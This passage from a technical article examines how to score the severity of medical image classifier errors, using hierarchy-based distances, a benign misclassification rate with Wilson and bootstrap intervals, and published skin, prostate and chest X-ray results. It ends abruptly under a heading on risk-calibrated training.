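Dividing by all images instead of all errors solves this problem. The program's score then rises from 14/100 = 0.14 to 24/100 = 0.24 when it makes the extra mistakes, correctly showing that it got worse. But this version mixes the number of errors with their severity. *Melan-Dx*, a system for diagnosing pigmented skin tumours from tissue images, uses a score of this type. An exact diagnosis gets 1 point, an error at the middle level of the tree gets 0.5, and an error at the broadest level gets 0.25. One version scored 0.636, compared with 0.516 for the same underlying model with ordinary retraining. Readers also need the accuracy to interpret such a score, because a program could score about 0.636 by being right 64% of the time and getting no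 points for its errors, or by being right 27% of the time and getting half a point for every error.

Scores from different trees are not comparable either. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) found that most classes in one popular photograph hierarchy have no close neighbour, so even the mildest possible mistake gets a high score. "No finding" has the same problem in the small chest tree, where it is alone on its branch and any error involving it scores 2.

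### Severity scores on real chest X-rays

Srivastava and Mishra brought the measure to chest X-rays in 2023, using seven image networks that were popular at the time. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so they needed a formula for sets of labels:

severity = (1 ÷ |J|) × the sum of LCA(i, j) over every i in I and j in J

Here J is the set of labels that the program missed, |J| is the number of labels in J, I is the set of labels that the program predicted wrongly, and LCA(i, j) is the height of the lowest common ancestor of i and j.

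The formula gives odd results in extreme cases. If an X-ray shows only consolidation and the program predicts effusion, oedema and a rib fracture, the severity is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, twice the height of the small tree. If the program predicts no labels at all, I is empty and the severity is 0, although the program missed the disease. If it finds the consolidation but adds a false fracture, J is empty and the formula divides by zero.

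The table gives the average severity for each network with ordinary training and with two methods that should have lowered it. AUROC, shown as a percentage, is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with a disease higher than a random one without it.

| Network | AUROC, ordinary training | Severity, ordinary training | Severity, corrected predictions | Severity, hierarchical training |
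|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.07 | 2.29 | 10.06 | 5.98 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.68 | 2.29 | 11.04 | 6.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.96 | 1.48 | 10.93 | 5.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.38 | 2.37 | 8.75 | 5.97 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 76.29 | 2.03 | 10.15 | 6.38 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 75.48 | 1.71 | 10.63 | 6.23 |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.17 | 2.83 | 9.42 | 6.04 |

Under ordinary training, a higher AUROC did not reliably mean less severe errors. DenseNet-121 had the best AUROC but middling severity, while EfficientNet-B4 had the second-worst AUROC and the second-best severity. MobileNetV2, a small network, had the worst severity, and ResNet-50 did better than the simpler ResNet-18, so these figures don't support Srivastava and Mishra's conclusion that simpler networks made less severe errors. The scores also varied widely around their averages. ResNet-50 scored 1.48 ± 2.58, and its corrected score was 10.93 ±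 4.63.

The correction from Karthik and colleagues replaces the most probable class with the class that has the lowest expected distance from the truth. Suppose the program using the small tree gives "no finding" a probability of 40%, effusion 35% and consolidation 25%. The expected distance is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for "no finding", 0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.05 for effusion and 0.35 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.15 for consolidation. The correction therefore changes the answer from "no finding" to effusion.

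On CheXpert, this correction raised the severity of every network's errors. Srivastava and Mishra's explanation is that the correction, like the hierarchical training, was designed for images with a single right answer, which is always a leaf of the tree. A CheXpert image can have several labels, and some labels are groups that contain others. For the hierarchical training, they had to keep only one disease label per image, which also lowered AUROC.

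Their adaptation of the correction may have caused part of the rise. It multiplies the table of distances by the program's probabilities and treats the results as predictions for all the labels. Those results are expected distances, so a cutoff meant for probabilities could switch on far too many labels. The size of the scores fits this explanation. The CheXpert tree has a height of 2, so each false label can add at most 2 to an image's severity, and an average of 10.93 requires more than five false labels per scored image. But ResNet-50's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the program finds, stayed at 0.71. That is hard to reconcile with so many false labels, so the cause remains uncertain.

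Du, Jena and colleagues (2025) changed the network itself in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*. Their "nested cascade" learns to separate broad groups of diseases in its early layers and finer ones in its later layers. They kept only X-rays with a single certain label, which left six classes. They scored an error's severity as the share of levels in the tree at which the classifier was wrong, so an error that starts at the second of four levels would score 0.75.

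The cascade had a severity of 0.40 and an accuracy of 59.78%, compared with 0.70 and 56.92% for a network with standard training. The test set had only 91 images, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about three X-rays. The severity of 0.70 is also puzzling. The standard network was wrong on 43% of the images, and no image can score more than 1, so its average severity should be at most 0.43 if the score reflects its final answers. Perhaps Du and colleagues scored each level using the predictions of a different layer. The standard network would then have a higher severity because its early layers had not been trained to recognise broad groups, and the cascade's lower severity would not show that its final mistakes were milder.

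### Catastrophic abstraction errors

Schaper and colleagues use the tree to identify only the worst errors, which they call catastrophic abstraction errors. In these errors, the predicted and true labels share only the root of the tree. For example, when the true label is a fracture, predicting a lung nodule is catastrophic, but predicting osteopenia is not.

Schaper and colleagues tested five vision-language models, which match an image to written descriptions, on X-rays from PadChest-GR, a collection of 4,555 images. Its findings already had a hierarchy, which they extended to 117 nodes. None of the models had been trained for this task. A model predicts every label whose score passes a threshold, which they chose in two ways. The ordinary threshold gives the best F1 score, and the risk-limited threshold gives the best F1 score that keeps catastrophic errors at or below 1% on the images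 used to choose it. The results below are percentages.

| Model | F1, ordinary threshold | Catastrophic errors, ordinary threshold | F1, risk-limited threshold | Catastrophic errors, risk-limited threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 22.35 | 19.5 | 17.93 | 0.9 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.36 | 11.6 | 14.75 | 2.4 |
| MedCLIP | 14.04 | 0.2 | 13.99 | 0.7 |
| CLIP | 11.51 | 0.5 | 10.14 | 1.5 |
| PubMedCLIP | 9.68 | 1.5 | 10.09 | 2.2 |

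Someone choosing a model by F1 score alone would have picked MedSigLIP, which made the most catastrophic errors. The risk-limited threshold cut its catastrophic error rate from 19.5% to 0.9% but also lowered its F1 score by about a fifth. But MedCLIP, CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which had low rates to begin with, made more catastrophic errors under the new threshold, and three of the five models ended up above the 1% limit.

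A model can also achieve a low rate of catastrophic errors simply by predicting many labels. Schaper and colleagues explain that a lower threshold helps because the model is then more likely to predict something on the correct branch. A program that predicted every label for every X-ray would never make a catastrophic error, but it would be useless. Another of their measures gives credit for near misses and reduces it as predictions get further from the truth. MedSigLIP's score on this measure fell from 21.49% to 8.24% under the risk-limited threshold. MedCLIP, which had the fewest catastrophic errors under the ordinary threshold, scored 0.03%.

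Retraining gave more convincing results. Schaper and colleagues trained CLIP on PadChest-GR images, which raised its F1 score to 24.38% under the ordinary threshold but also raised its catastrophic error rate to 35.6%. When they also trained it to follow the tree, the catastrophic error rate fell to 6.4% and the F1 score to 21.79%. Adding the risk-limited threshold lowered them further, to 1.6% and 21.17%.

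Even a low rate leaves out some dangerous mistakes. If an X-ray shows a fracture and an effusion and the program reports only the fracture, the missed effusion doesn't count because the reported and correct labels share a branch. Mistaking a pneumothorax (air around the lung) for another disease on the "pulmonary and pleural" branch wouldn't count either. A pneumothorax can be deadly if doctors don't diagnose it quickly, as Pham, Le and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*.

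### Near does not mean harmless

Effusion and consolidation are neighbours in the small tree, so confusing them gets the mildest score. Yet doctors may need to drain an effusion through the chest wall, while consolidation caused by pneumonia usually calls for antibiotics. Srivastava and Mishra give this pair as an example of diseases that look similar but can need vastly different treatments. Asadi and colleagues grouped diseases partly by their appearance on X-rays, which makes more sense for helping a program learn than for grading its errors, because a program will most often confuse diseases that look alike.

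Someone else could reasonably put effusion on a separate branch for diseases of the membranes around the lung, which would give the same mistake a score of 2. Researchers also disagree on the tree for CheXpert. Pham and colleagues treat consolidation as a group with other diseases below it, but *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) lists only lung opacity and an enlarged central chest area as groups.

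Using an official classification doesn't solve the problem. In ICD-10, melanoma (C43) and moles (D22) are both in the chapter on neoplasms, or abnormal growths, while seborrhoeic keratosis (L82), a common benign keratosis, is in the chapter on skin diseases. A tree built from these codes would therefore count mistaking a melanoma for a mole as a milder error than mistaking a mole for a keratosis. Trees built by computer can also be flawed. Du and colleagues built one by clustering the CheXpert label names by meaning, and it failed to separate "No Finding" from the diseases.

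Tree distance also ignores the direction of an error. In the small tree, predicting "no finding" for a consolidation scores 2, and so does predicting consolidation for a healthy chest. The first patient may go home with untreated pneumonia, while the second will probably get unnecessary tests or antibiotics. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this symmetry a fundamental limitation of distance-based methods. They mention that Yu and colleagues extended these methods to skin lesions, using "prototypical decision trees" to favour less severe mistakes.

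Because tree distances are symmetric, the correction described above never changes the answer if one class has a probability above 50%. Karthik and colleagues prove this for trees of any shape. A program that gives "no finding" 51% and consolidation 49% will therefore still report "no finding", although few doctors would dismiss a 49% chance of consolidation. Weights that penalize a missed disease more than a false alarm can change that answer.

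Trees are also poor at representing diseases that come in stages, because the two largest distances among any three classes are always equal. If prostate cancer grades 3 and 4 share a small group that excludes grade 5, then grade 5 is equally far from both. A doctor might see 3 as close to 4 and 4 as close to 5, but 3 as far from 5, and no tree can represent that. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour et al., 2026) deals with a similar problem in bone marrow cells, which mature through stages. It treats confusions between adjacent stages as the mildest errors and confusions between different cell families as the most severe.

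Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* that a tree can reflect how much a program's users mind each mistake, rather than biology. For a medical classifier, the tree could group diseases by treatment and urgency. This would separate effusion from consolidation, but the distance between two diseases would still be the same in both directions.

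For the benign misclassification rate, a tree is most useful for drafting a large severity matrix. Clinicians can provisionally count every distant pair as non-benign and concentrate on the close pairs, which might be dangerous to confuse even though they share a branch. In the small chest tree, that leaves 8 of the 30 kinds of error to check. Some distant pairs will turn out to be harmless to confuse, like the mole and the keratosis in ICD-10, so the provisional rate may be too low, but that is safer than counting a dangerous confusion as benign.

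## Calculating the rate from a confusion matrix

Once clinicians have filled in the severity matrix, calculating the benign misclassification rate takes only a few sums. But a higher rate doesn't always mean safer predictions for patients with cancer.

### The formula

Rewrite the severity matrix with a 1 for every harmless kind of error and a 0 everywhere else, including the diagonal. Then calculate the rate in four steps:

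1. Multiply each count in the confusion matrix by the number in the same cell of the severity matrix.
2. Add up the products to get the number of benign misclassifications.
3. Add up all the counts off the diagonal to get the number of errors.
4. Divide the number of benign misclassifications by the number of errors.

In symbols, let n(i, j) be the number of images of class i that the classifier predicted as class j, and let s(i, j) be the 1 or 0 for that cell. Then

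benign misclassification rate = Σ s(i, j) × n(i, j) ÷ Σ n(i, j),

where both sums cover every pair with i ≠ j. For the invented classifier A, which sorts moles, keratoses and melanomas, the calculation looks like this:

| True class | Predicted class | Images | Severity entry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | Keratosis | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Mole | Melanoma | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keratosis | Mole | 35 | 1 | 35 |
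| Keratosis | Melanoma | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | Mole | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | Keratosis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 80 |

The rate is 80/100 = 80%.

The confusion matrix and the severity matrix need the true classes on the same axis. If the severity matrix isn't symmetric, a transposed confusion matrix gives the wrong rate. This asymmetry arises, for example, when a panel of clinicians accepts a prediction of melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma but rejects the reverse.

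Some disagreements with the reference diagnosis may not be errors. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the reviewer had a separate category for cases in which the system's answer and the reference were both defensible. Anyone who excludes such cases should remove them from both the harmless errors and the total errors, and report how many there were. Counting them as errors but not as harmless ones would lower the rate.

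### The link with accuracy

Suppose that a classifier makes E errors on N images, and B of the errors are benign. The share of all images with a non-benign error is then

(E − B) ÷ N = (E ÷ N) × (1 − B ÷ E) = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − benign misclassification rate).

For classifier A, this is 10% × 20% = 2% of images. For classifier B, which has the same accuracy but a benign misclassification rate of 20%, it is 10% × 80% = 8%. The myeloma study's figure of 7.0% for clinically significant errors is also a share of all images, so a reader would need the total number of errors to convert it into a benign misclassification rate.

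There is a similar link with group accuracy, the share of images that the classifier places in the right diagnostic group. If the harmless errors are exactly those within a group, then

group accuracy = accuracy + B ÷ N.

Rearranging this gives the rate from two percentages that papers often publish:

benign misclassification rate = (group accuracy − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy).

For example, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report an accuracy of 79.23% and a group accuracy of 85.45% for their skin classifier in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*. The rate is (85.45 − 79.23) ÷ (100 − 79.23) = 6.22 ÷ 20.77 = 29.9%. Using group accuracy this way doesn't work if the severity matrix doesn't match the groups. If confusions between malignant classes count as non-benign, accuracy plus harmless errors comes to only 83.5%, so the group accuracy would give too high a rate.

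The error counts should also agree with the accuracy. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compare two ways of training a skin classifier. One version has an accuracy of 80.9% and error counts that add up to 410, which implies about 2,100 test images. The other has an accuracy of 76.1% and 417 errors, which implies about 1,700. Both versions should have had the same test set, so the counts and accuracies can't all describe the same predictions. A rate calculated from those counts shouldn't be reported beside those accuracies.

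### How targeted error correction works

*Improving Model Safety* is a good example for applying the formulas because it reports the errors before and after a change to the predictions. The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds two small programs to check the classifier's predictions.

The original classifier is a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, which assigns a probability to each of the seven ISIC 2018 skin classes. An error detector uses these probabilities to predict whether the top prediction is right. If the detector flags an error, an error type classifier predicts whether the mistake is within one diagnostic group or between the two. The method changes the prediction only if the mistake is classified as between groups, replacing it with the most probable class in the opposite group.

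Suppose the network gives a lesion a 45% chance of being a melanoma, 40% a mole and 15% a benign keratosis, so it predicts melanoma. If the detector flags this prediction as wrong and the second program classifies the error as one between the malignant and benign groups, the final answer becomes "mole". If the second program classifies the lesion as some other malignant class, the answer stays "melanoma", because the network's second choice might be worse.

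Both programs are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and neither takes the image as input. Together they add only 0.1 milliseconds per image. They were trained on the probabilities that the network gave to its own training images. Networks are usually more confident, and more often right, on images they were trained on, so this may have prepared the detector poorly for new ones.

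The detector's precision of 0.67 and F1 score of 0.49 imply that it flagged about 180 of the 1,512 test images, and that the network had misclassified about 120 of those. It therefore missed about 190 of the network's 314 errors and wrongly flagged about 60 correct predictions. The error type classifier did better, with an accuracy of 88%.

### Results on skin and prostate images

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the method on ISIC 2018 and SICAPv2, the collection of prostate tissue patches. The rates below use their diagnostic groups, so confusions between cancer grades count as harmless.

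| | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1,198 | 1,262 | 1,452 | 1,468 |
| Errors within the benign group | 64 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors within the malignant group | 30 | 27 | 479 | 487 |
| False alarms | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Missed malignancies | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| All errors | 314 | 250 | 670 | 654 |
| Benign misclassification rate | 29.9% | 42.0% | 71.5% | 74.5% |

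False alarms account for the whole 34.1% fall in dangerous errors on skin images, while missed malignancies rose by three.

The rise in accuracy came entirely from benign lesions. The network's errors on them fell from 217 to 153, a net gain of 64 correct predictions. On malignant lesions, it made 97 errors both before the correction (67 + 30) and after it (70 + 27).

Calculating the rate separately for each group shows this. The harmless share of errors rose from 64/217 = 29% to 78/153 = 51% for benign lesions, but fell from 30/97 = 31% to 27/97 = 28% for malignant ones. The overall rise from 29.9% to 42.0% combines a large improvement for people without cancer and a slight deterioration for people with it.

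Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates explain the results differently, calling the rise in errors within a group, from 94 to 105, a positive outcome. They say the method caught severe errors, such as a malignant lesion predicted as benign, and turned those it couldn't fully correct into milder ones, such as a prediction of the wrong malignant class.

That doesn't fit the skin counts. If missed malignancies had mostly become confusions between malignant classes, those confusions would have increased, but they fell from 30 to 27. The extra harmless errors were all on benign lesions. Some missed malignancies may have moved as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe, but then even more malignant lesions must have moved into the benign group.

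Three more missed malignancies are too few to show that the method makes such errors more common, and it seems to have made little difference to them. Whether the large fall in false alarms would justify three more missed malignancies depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The number of malignant images would help put the three additional misses in context, but *Improving Model Safety* doesn't give it. The paper describes the test set as a random 15% of ISIC's 10,015 images, which would be 1,502. The official test set in ISIC's *Challenge 2018* has exactly 1,512, so Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates probably used that one. Their *Risk-Calibrated Learning* reports 121 missed malignancies and a critical error rate of 39.41%, which implies 307 malignant images. If the test set was the same, the correction raised the miss rate from 67/307 = 21.8% to 70/307 = 22.8%.

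The same figure may explain why the method mostly removed false alarms. With 307 malignant images, the original network would have predicted a malignant class for 393 images, of which 153 (39%) were actually benign. It would have predicted a benign class for 1,119 images, of which only 67 (6%) were actually malignant. A program that looks for likely mistakes will find most of them among the malignant predictions, and correcting those means changing them to benign.

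A simpler approach achieves much of the same gain. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a ResNet-50 to choose only between benign and malignant, and it was right 89.4% of the time. The seven-class network placed 85.5% of images in the right group before correction and 90.4% after. The two-class network makes non-benign errors on 10.6% of images, compared with 9.6% for the corrected seven-class network. Their benign misclassification rates would make the two-class network look far worse, because its rate is 0%, as it is for any two-class program, while the corrected network's is 42%.

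The explanation fits the prostate patches much better. Missed malignancies fell by 21, from 136 to 115, while confusions between cancer grades rose by eight, so errors on cancerous tissue fell by 13 overall. In net terms, 13 of the 21 patches were now graded correctly and eight were given the wrong cancer grade. False alarms fell by three. The reported reduction in dangerous errors was 12.6%, about a third as large as for skin, but here the method did reduce missed cancers.

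Even so, the prostate detector was weak. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 130 patches, of which the network had misclassified only about half. It found fewer than one in ten of the network's errors. The improvement would be more convincing if it were repeated on another set of patients.

### Averaging over images or classes

The formula pools all the errors, so a class with many errors has more influence than a class with few. The alternative is to calculate a rate for each true class and average the results. For classifier A, the rates are 45/50 = 90% for moles, 35/40 = 87.5% for keratoses and 0/10 = 0% for melanomas. The average is 59%, compared with a pooled rate of 80%.

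*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for averaging measures such as sensitivity over classes, which is that it stops results on common diseases from hiding poor results on rare ones. This argument works less well for the benign misclassification rate. Melanoma is the only malignant class in the invented example, so its rate is 0% however good the classifier is. A class with no errors has no rate, and leaving it out would remove the classifier's best results from the average.

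Averages over classes, such as balanced accuracy, also need more data. André and colleagues found that a reasonably reliable confidence interval took about 50 images for accuracy and about three times as many for balanced accuracy. It's better to report the pooled rate with separate rates for benign and malignant cases, as in the skin example, because averaging the two would hide the difference between them.

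### The mix of diseases

The rate also depends on how common each disease is in the test set, even when the classifier's accuracy on each disease stays the same. Suppose classifier A is tested on the same 800 benign lesions but 800 melanomas instead of 200, and still misses 5% of the melanomas. It then makes 80 harmless errors, raises 10 false alarms and misses 40 malignancies, so its rate falls from 80% to 80/130 = 62%. With only 20 melanomas, it would miss one, and the rate would be 80/91 = 88%.

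*Malignancy Prediction and Lesion Identification from Clinical Dermatological Images* (2021) reports that moles make up 67% of ISIC 2018 but only 27% of another test set. The three malignant classes make up about 20% of the first and 48% of the second. Comparing the rates of two classifiers, each tested on a different one of these sets, would therefore reveal little about which makes milder mistakes.

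A clinic can adjust a published confusion matrix to its own patients. For each true class i, let e(i) be the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, b(i) the share with a harmless error and w(i) the share of the clinic's patients with that disease. The expected rate is

Σ w(i) × b(i) ÷ Σ w(i) × e(i).

This assumes that the classifier is as accurate on each disease at the clinic as it is on the test set. That may not be true if the clinic uses a different camera or sees patients at earlier stages of disease.

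### Images with several diagnoses

When a chest X-ray shows several diseases, a wrong prediction may not correspond to a single true class. André and colleagues treat this task as a set of separate yes-or-no questions, one for each disease, so every error is either a missed finding or a false finding. None of these errors is a confusion between similar diseases that could be looked up in a severity matrix, so clinicians have to rate the missed and false findings instead.

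The researcher must then choose between counting findings and counting images. Suppose a program makes mistakes on three X-rays. Two have one harmless mistake each, and the third has two harmless mistakes and one dangerous one. Counting findings gives a rate of 4/5 = 80%. Counting images gives a rate of 2/3 = 67% if an image counts as benign only when all its mistakes are harmless.

Counting images is usually more sensible than counting separate findings, because doctors treat the whole patient. It also lets clinicians judge findings in combination. For example, missing a small effusion might be harmless if the program reports the heart failure that caused it, but not if it reports a healthy chest.

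### Confidence intervals

A rate based on a limited number of errors is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. André and colleagues compared methods for calculating these intervals on 12 medical classification tasks, with 19 models per task. They simulated thousands of test sets from each model's results and checked how often the intervals contained the true value.

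For accuracy, the Wilson interval worked best on very small samples. With ten images, it contained the true value close to 95% of the time in a typical case, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set, and 88% for a more complicated bootstrap called BCa. The differences mattered little above about 25 images. André and colleagues didn't test the benign misclassification rate, but it is also a simple proportion, so the Wilson interval is a good choice if the errors are independent.

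If p is the rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n).

For the 94 harmless errors among 314 on the skin images, this gives

(0.2994 + 0.0061 ± 0.0510) ÷ 1.0122,

or 25.1% to 35.2%. The n in the formula must be the 314 errors. Using all 1,512 images by mistake would give 27.7% to 32.3%, an interval less than half as wide.

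The rate is harder to estimate for accurate classifiers because they make few errors. One brain tumour classifier in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* was 99.5% accurate, which would mean seven errors on a test set of 1,400 images. If six of the seven were harmless, the rate would be 86%, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use. A classifier with 99% accuracy would need about 31,400 test images to produce as many errors as the skin classifier made on 1,512.

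The Wald interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is also unreliable for small counts. For six out of seven, it gives 60% to 112%, but a rate cannot exceed 100%. For seven out of seven, it gives 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty despite the sample of only seven errors. The Wilson interval for seven out of seven is 65% to 100%.

If a classifier makes no errors, the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Software may print a zero, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier made errors and all of them were harmful. The results should instead list the rate as undefined and give the number of images. They can still include an interval for non-benign errors as a share of all images. With no errors on 200 images, the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.9%.

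Comparing two rates on the same images requires a different method. After correction, the skin classifier's rate was 42.0%, with a Wilson interval of 36.0% to 48.2%. This doesn't overlap with the earlier interval, but comparing them ignores the fact that most of the predictions were the same before and after. The percentile bootstrap can take this into account:

1. Draw 1,512 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
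2. Calculate both rates on the drawn images and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the differences and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

Bootstrapping a confidence interval requires the predictions for every image, not just the totals in a published table. It usually takes seconds to run 9,999 repetitions. André and colleagues found the percentile method the most robust across the measures they tested. They warn that the BCa method, the default in the popular Python library SciPy, failed badly in some of their tests.

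### Several images of the same patient

These intervals assume that the images are independent. If several images come from the same patient, the classifier may make the same mistake on each of them, and André and colleagues warn that ignoring this generally makes intervals too narrow. The official ISIC 2018 test set has 1,512 images of 1,223 lesions, so the 64 extra correct predictions that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe as "64 additional patients correctly diagnosed" may come from fewer than 64 patients.

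The problem is greater for the prostate results. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) report in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* that the SICAPv2 test set has 2,122 patches from 31 slides and 21 patients. The counts in *Improving Model Safety* also add up to 2,122. The drop of 21 in missed malignancies could therefore come from just one or two patients.

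A single patient can account for a large share of a classifier's errors. *Magnification-independent Histopathological Image Classification with Similarity-based Multi-scale Embeddings* (2021) reports that a breast tissue classifier got 74 of 95 images wrong for one patient with malignant tissue. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on all other patients, 60 of them harmless. Adding 74 missed malignancies from one patient would lower its benign misclassification rate from 60% to 60/174 = 34%.

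One remedy is to combine each patient's images into a single diagnosis, for example by majority vote, and count every patient once. This suits a clinic that would also combine the images. Otherwise, researchers can keep the image counts but have the bootstrap draw whole patients instead of images. With 21 patients, the confidence interval may be very wide, but it will reflect how few people the test included.

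Repeated images of a lesion cause a separate problem when they are divided between the training and test sets, because the classifier may recognise the lesion instead of the disease. The ISIC training set has 10,015 images of 7,470 lesions, so splitting it at random by image will often put pictures of the same lesion in different sets. *Less Is More* (2026) found 765 lesions in more than one part of an existing split of HAM10000, the source of these images. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found 641 lesions in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a benchmark made from the same collection.

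A public brain tumour benchmark has the same problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced part of it to a source with 3,064 image slices from 233 patients. Of the test images the study could trace, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

This kind of leakage tends to make accuracy look too high. Its effect on the benign misclassification rate is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the errors it removes are mostly harmless or mostly harmful. *Less Is More* avoids the problem by keeping all images of a lesion in the same part of the split. For scans and tissue samples, researchers should keep all images of a patient together.

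## Reading the rate beside accuracy and sensitivity

Accuracy measures how many errors a classifier makes, and the benign misclassification rate measures what share of them are harmless. Anyone who publishes one should publish the other. Together they still may not reveal a large rise or fall in missed cancers, so a reader also needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Why the rate needs accuracy

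Accuracy doesn't show what kind of errors a classifier makes, as the invented classifiers A and B illustrate, but such measures stay in use partly out of habit. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 24% of 138 medical image analysis competitions, the organisers' reason for their choice of measures was common practice.

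A useless program can also have the highest accuracy. In the BUS-BRA collection of breast ultrasound images, 1,268 of the 1,875 images are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would be 67.63% accurate and miss the cancer in the other 607. *Can Multimodal Decision Models Classify Breast Ultrasound Images?* tested two models with three prompts each on this collection, and all six combinations were less accurate than that program would be.

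The benign misclassification rate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how many errors a classifier makes. The hypothetical classifiers below each make 10 harmful errors on 1,000 images.

| All errors | Harmful errors | Harmless errors | Accuracy | Benign misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 98% | 50% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
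| 200 | 10 | 190 | 80% | 95% |

The rate rises down the table although no patient is any safer. This always happens when a classifier makes extra harmless errors. If it makes E errors, B of them benign, and then makes n more benign ones, the rate changes by

(B + n) ÷ (E + n) − B ÷ E = n × (E − B) ÷ (E × (E + n)),

which is positive unless every error was harmless to begin with. Average tree distance is slightly harder to inflate. Karthik and colleagues show that it improves only if the extra mistakes are milder than the existing average.

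For the same reason, the rate can fall when a classifier improves. If a developer eliminated 180 harmless errors from the classifier in the last row, the classifier would be better, but its rate would fall from 95% to 50%.

*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* suggests the sensible standard that an improved method should make mistakes less severe without making more of them.

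That standard also works for comparing two classifiers. If one is at least as accurate as the other and has a higher benign misclassification rate, it makes fewer harmful errors. If one has the better accuracy and the other has the better rate, we have to multiply each classifier's error rate by the share of its errors that are harmful. Suppose X has an accuracy of 92% and a benign misclassification rate of 60%, while Y has an accuracy of 88% and a rate of 75%. X makes harmful errors on 8% × 40% = 3.2% of images and Y on 12% × 25% = 3.0%. Y makes slightly fewer harmful errors, even though it makes 50% more errors overall.

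Group accuracy adds little to the benign misclassification rate and accuracy, because it can be calculated from them if the severity matrix matches the diagnostic groups. Reinke and colleagues advise choosing measures that capture different properties. They mention three competitions whose organizers unknowingly ranked entries by two versions of the same measure.

### Why both need the miss rate

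A missed melanoma and a false alarm both count as one non-benign error, so neither accuracy nor the benign misclassification rate can distinguish them. This matters when comparing extreme programs, such as one that calls every skin lesion a mole, and so misses every melanoma, and one that calls every lesion a melanoma.

*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) gives the mix of lesions in the ISIC 2018 training images: 66.9% moles, 13.5% other benign lesions, 11.1% melanomas and 8.4% other malignant lesions. If we count confusions within a diagnostic group as harmless, the programs would score as follows on a test set with the same mix.

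| Program's answer | Accuracy | Benign misclassification rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "mole" | 67% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "melanoma" | 11% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

The program that never finds a cancer has a benign misclassification rate of 41%, almost the same as the skin classifier's 42% after targeted error correction. The program's lower accuracy (67% compared with 83%) might make a reader suspicious, but only the miss rate shows that it misses every cancer.

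A paper can report sensitivity and specificity instead of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, as long as it gives both. The second program has a miss rate of zero.

### How risk-calibrated training works

In April 2026, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates published *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, a method that changes how a network learns from its errors. It greatly reduced missed skin cancers, but the improvement would not be visible in either accuracy or the benign misclassification rate.

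Ordinary training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty calculated from its predictions on images with known diagnoses. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If it assigns a melanoma a 20% chance of being a melanoma, the penalty is −ln(0.2) = 1.61, whether the remaining 80% goes to "mole" or to another cancer.

The risk-calibrated penalty multiplies this number by an entry from the severity matrix:

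penalty = M(true class, predicted class) × −ln(p).

The predicted class is whichever one the network currently considers most probable. With the preferred values of 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed malignancy, a probability of 20% for the true class leads to these penalties:

| True class | Current prediction | Multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | 1 | 1.6 |
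| Mole | Melanoma | 5 | 8.0 |
| Melanoma | Mole | 20 | 32.2 |

Correcting a missed melanoma therefore reduces the network's penalty far more than correcting a confusion between two cancers. A common alternative gives each class a fixed weight, usually a larger one for rare diseases. This penalizes the network equally for predicting a melanoma as a mole or as a basal cell carcinoma.

### What it did to skin lesion errors

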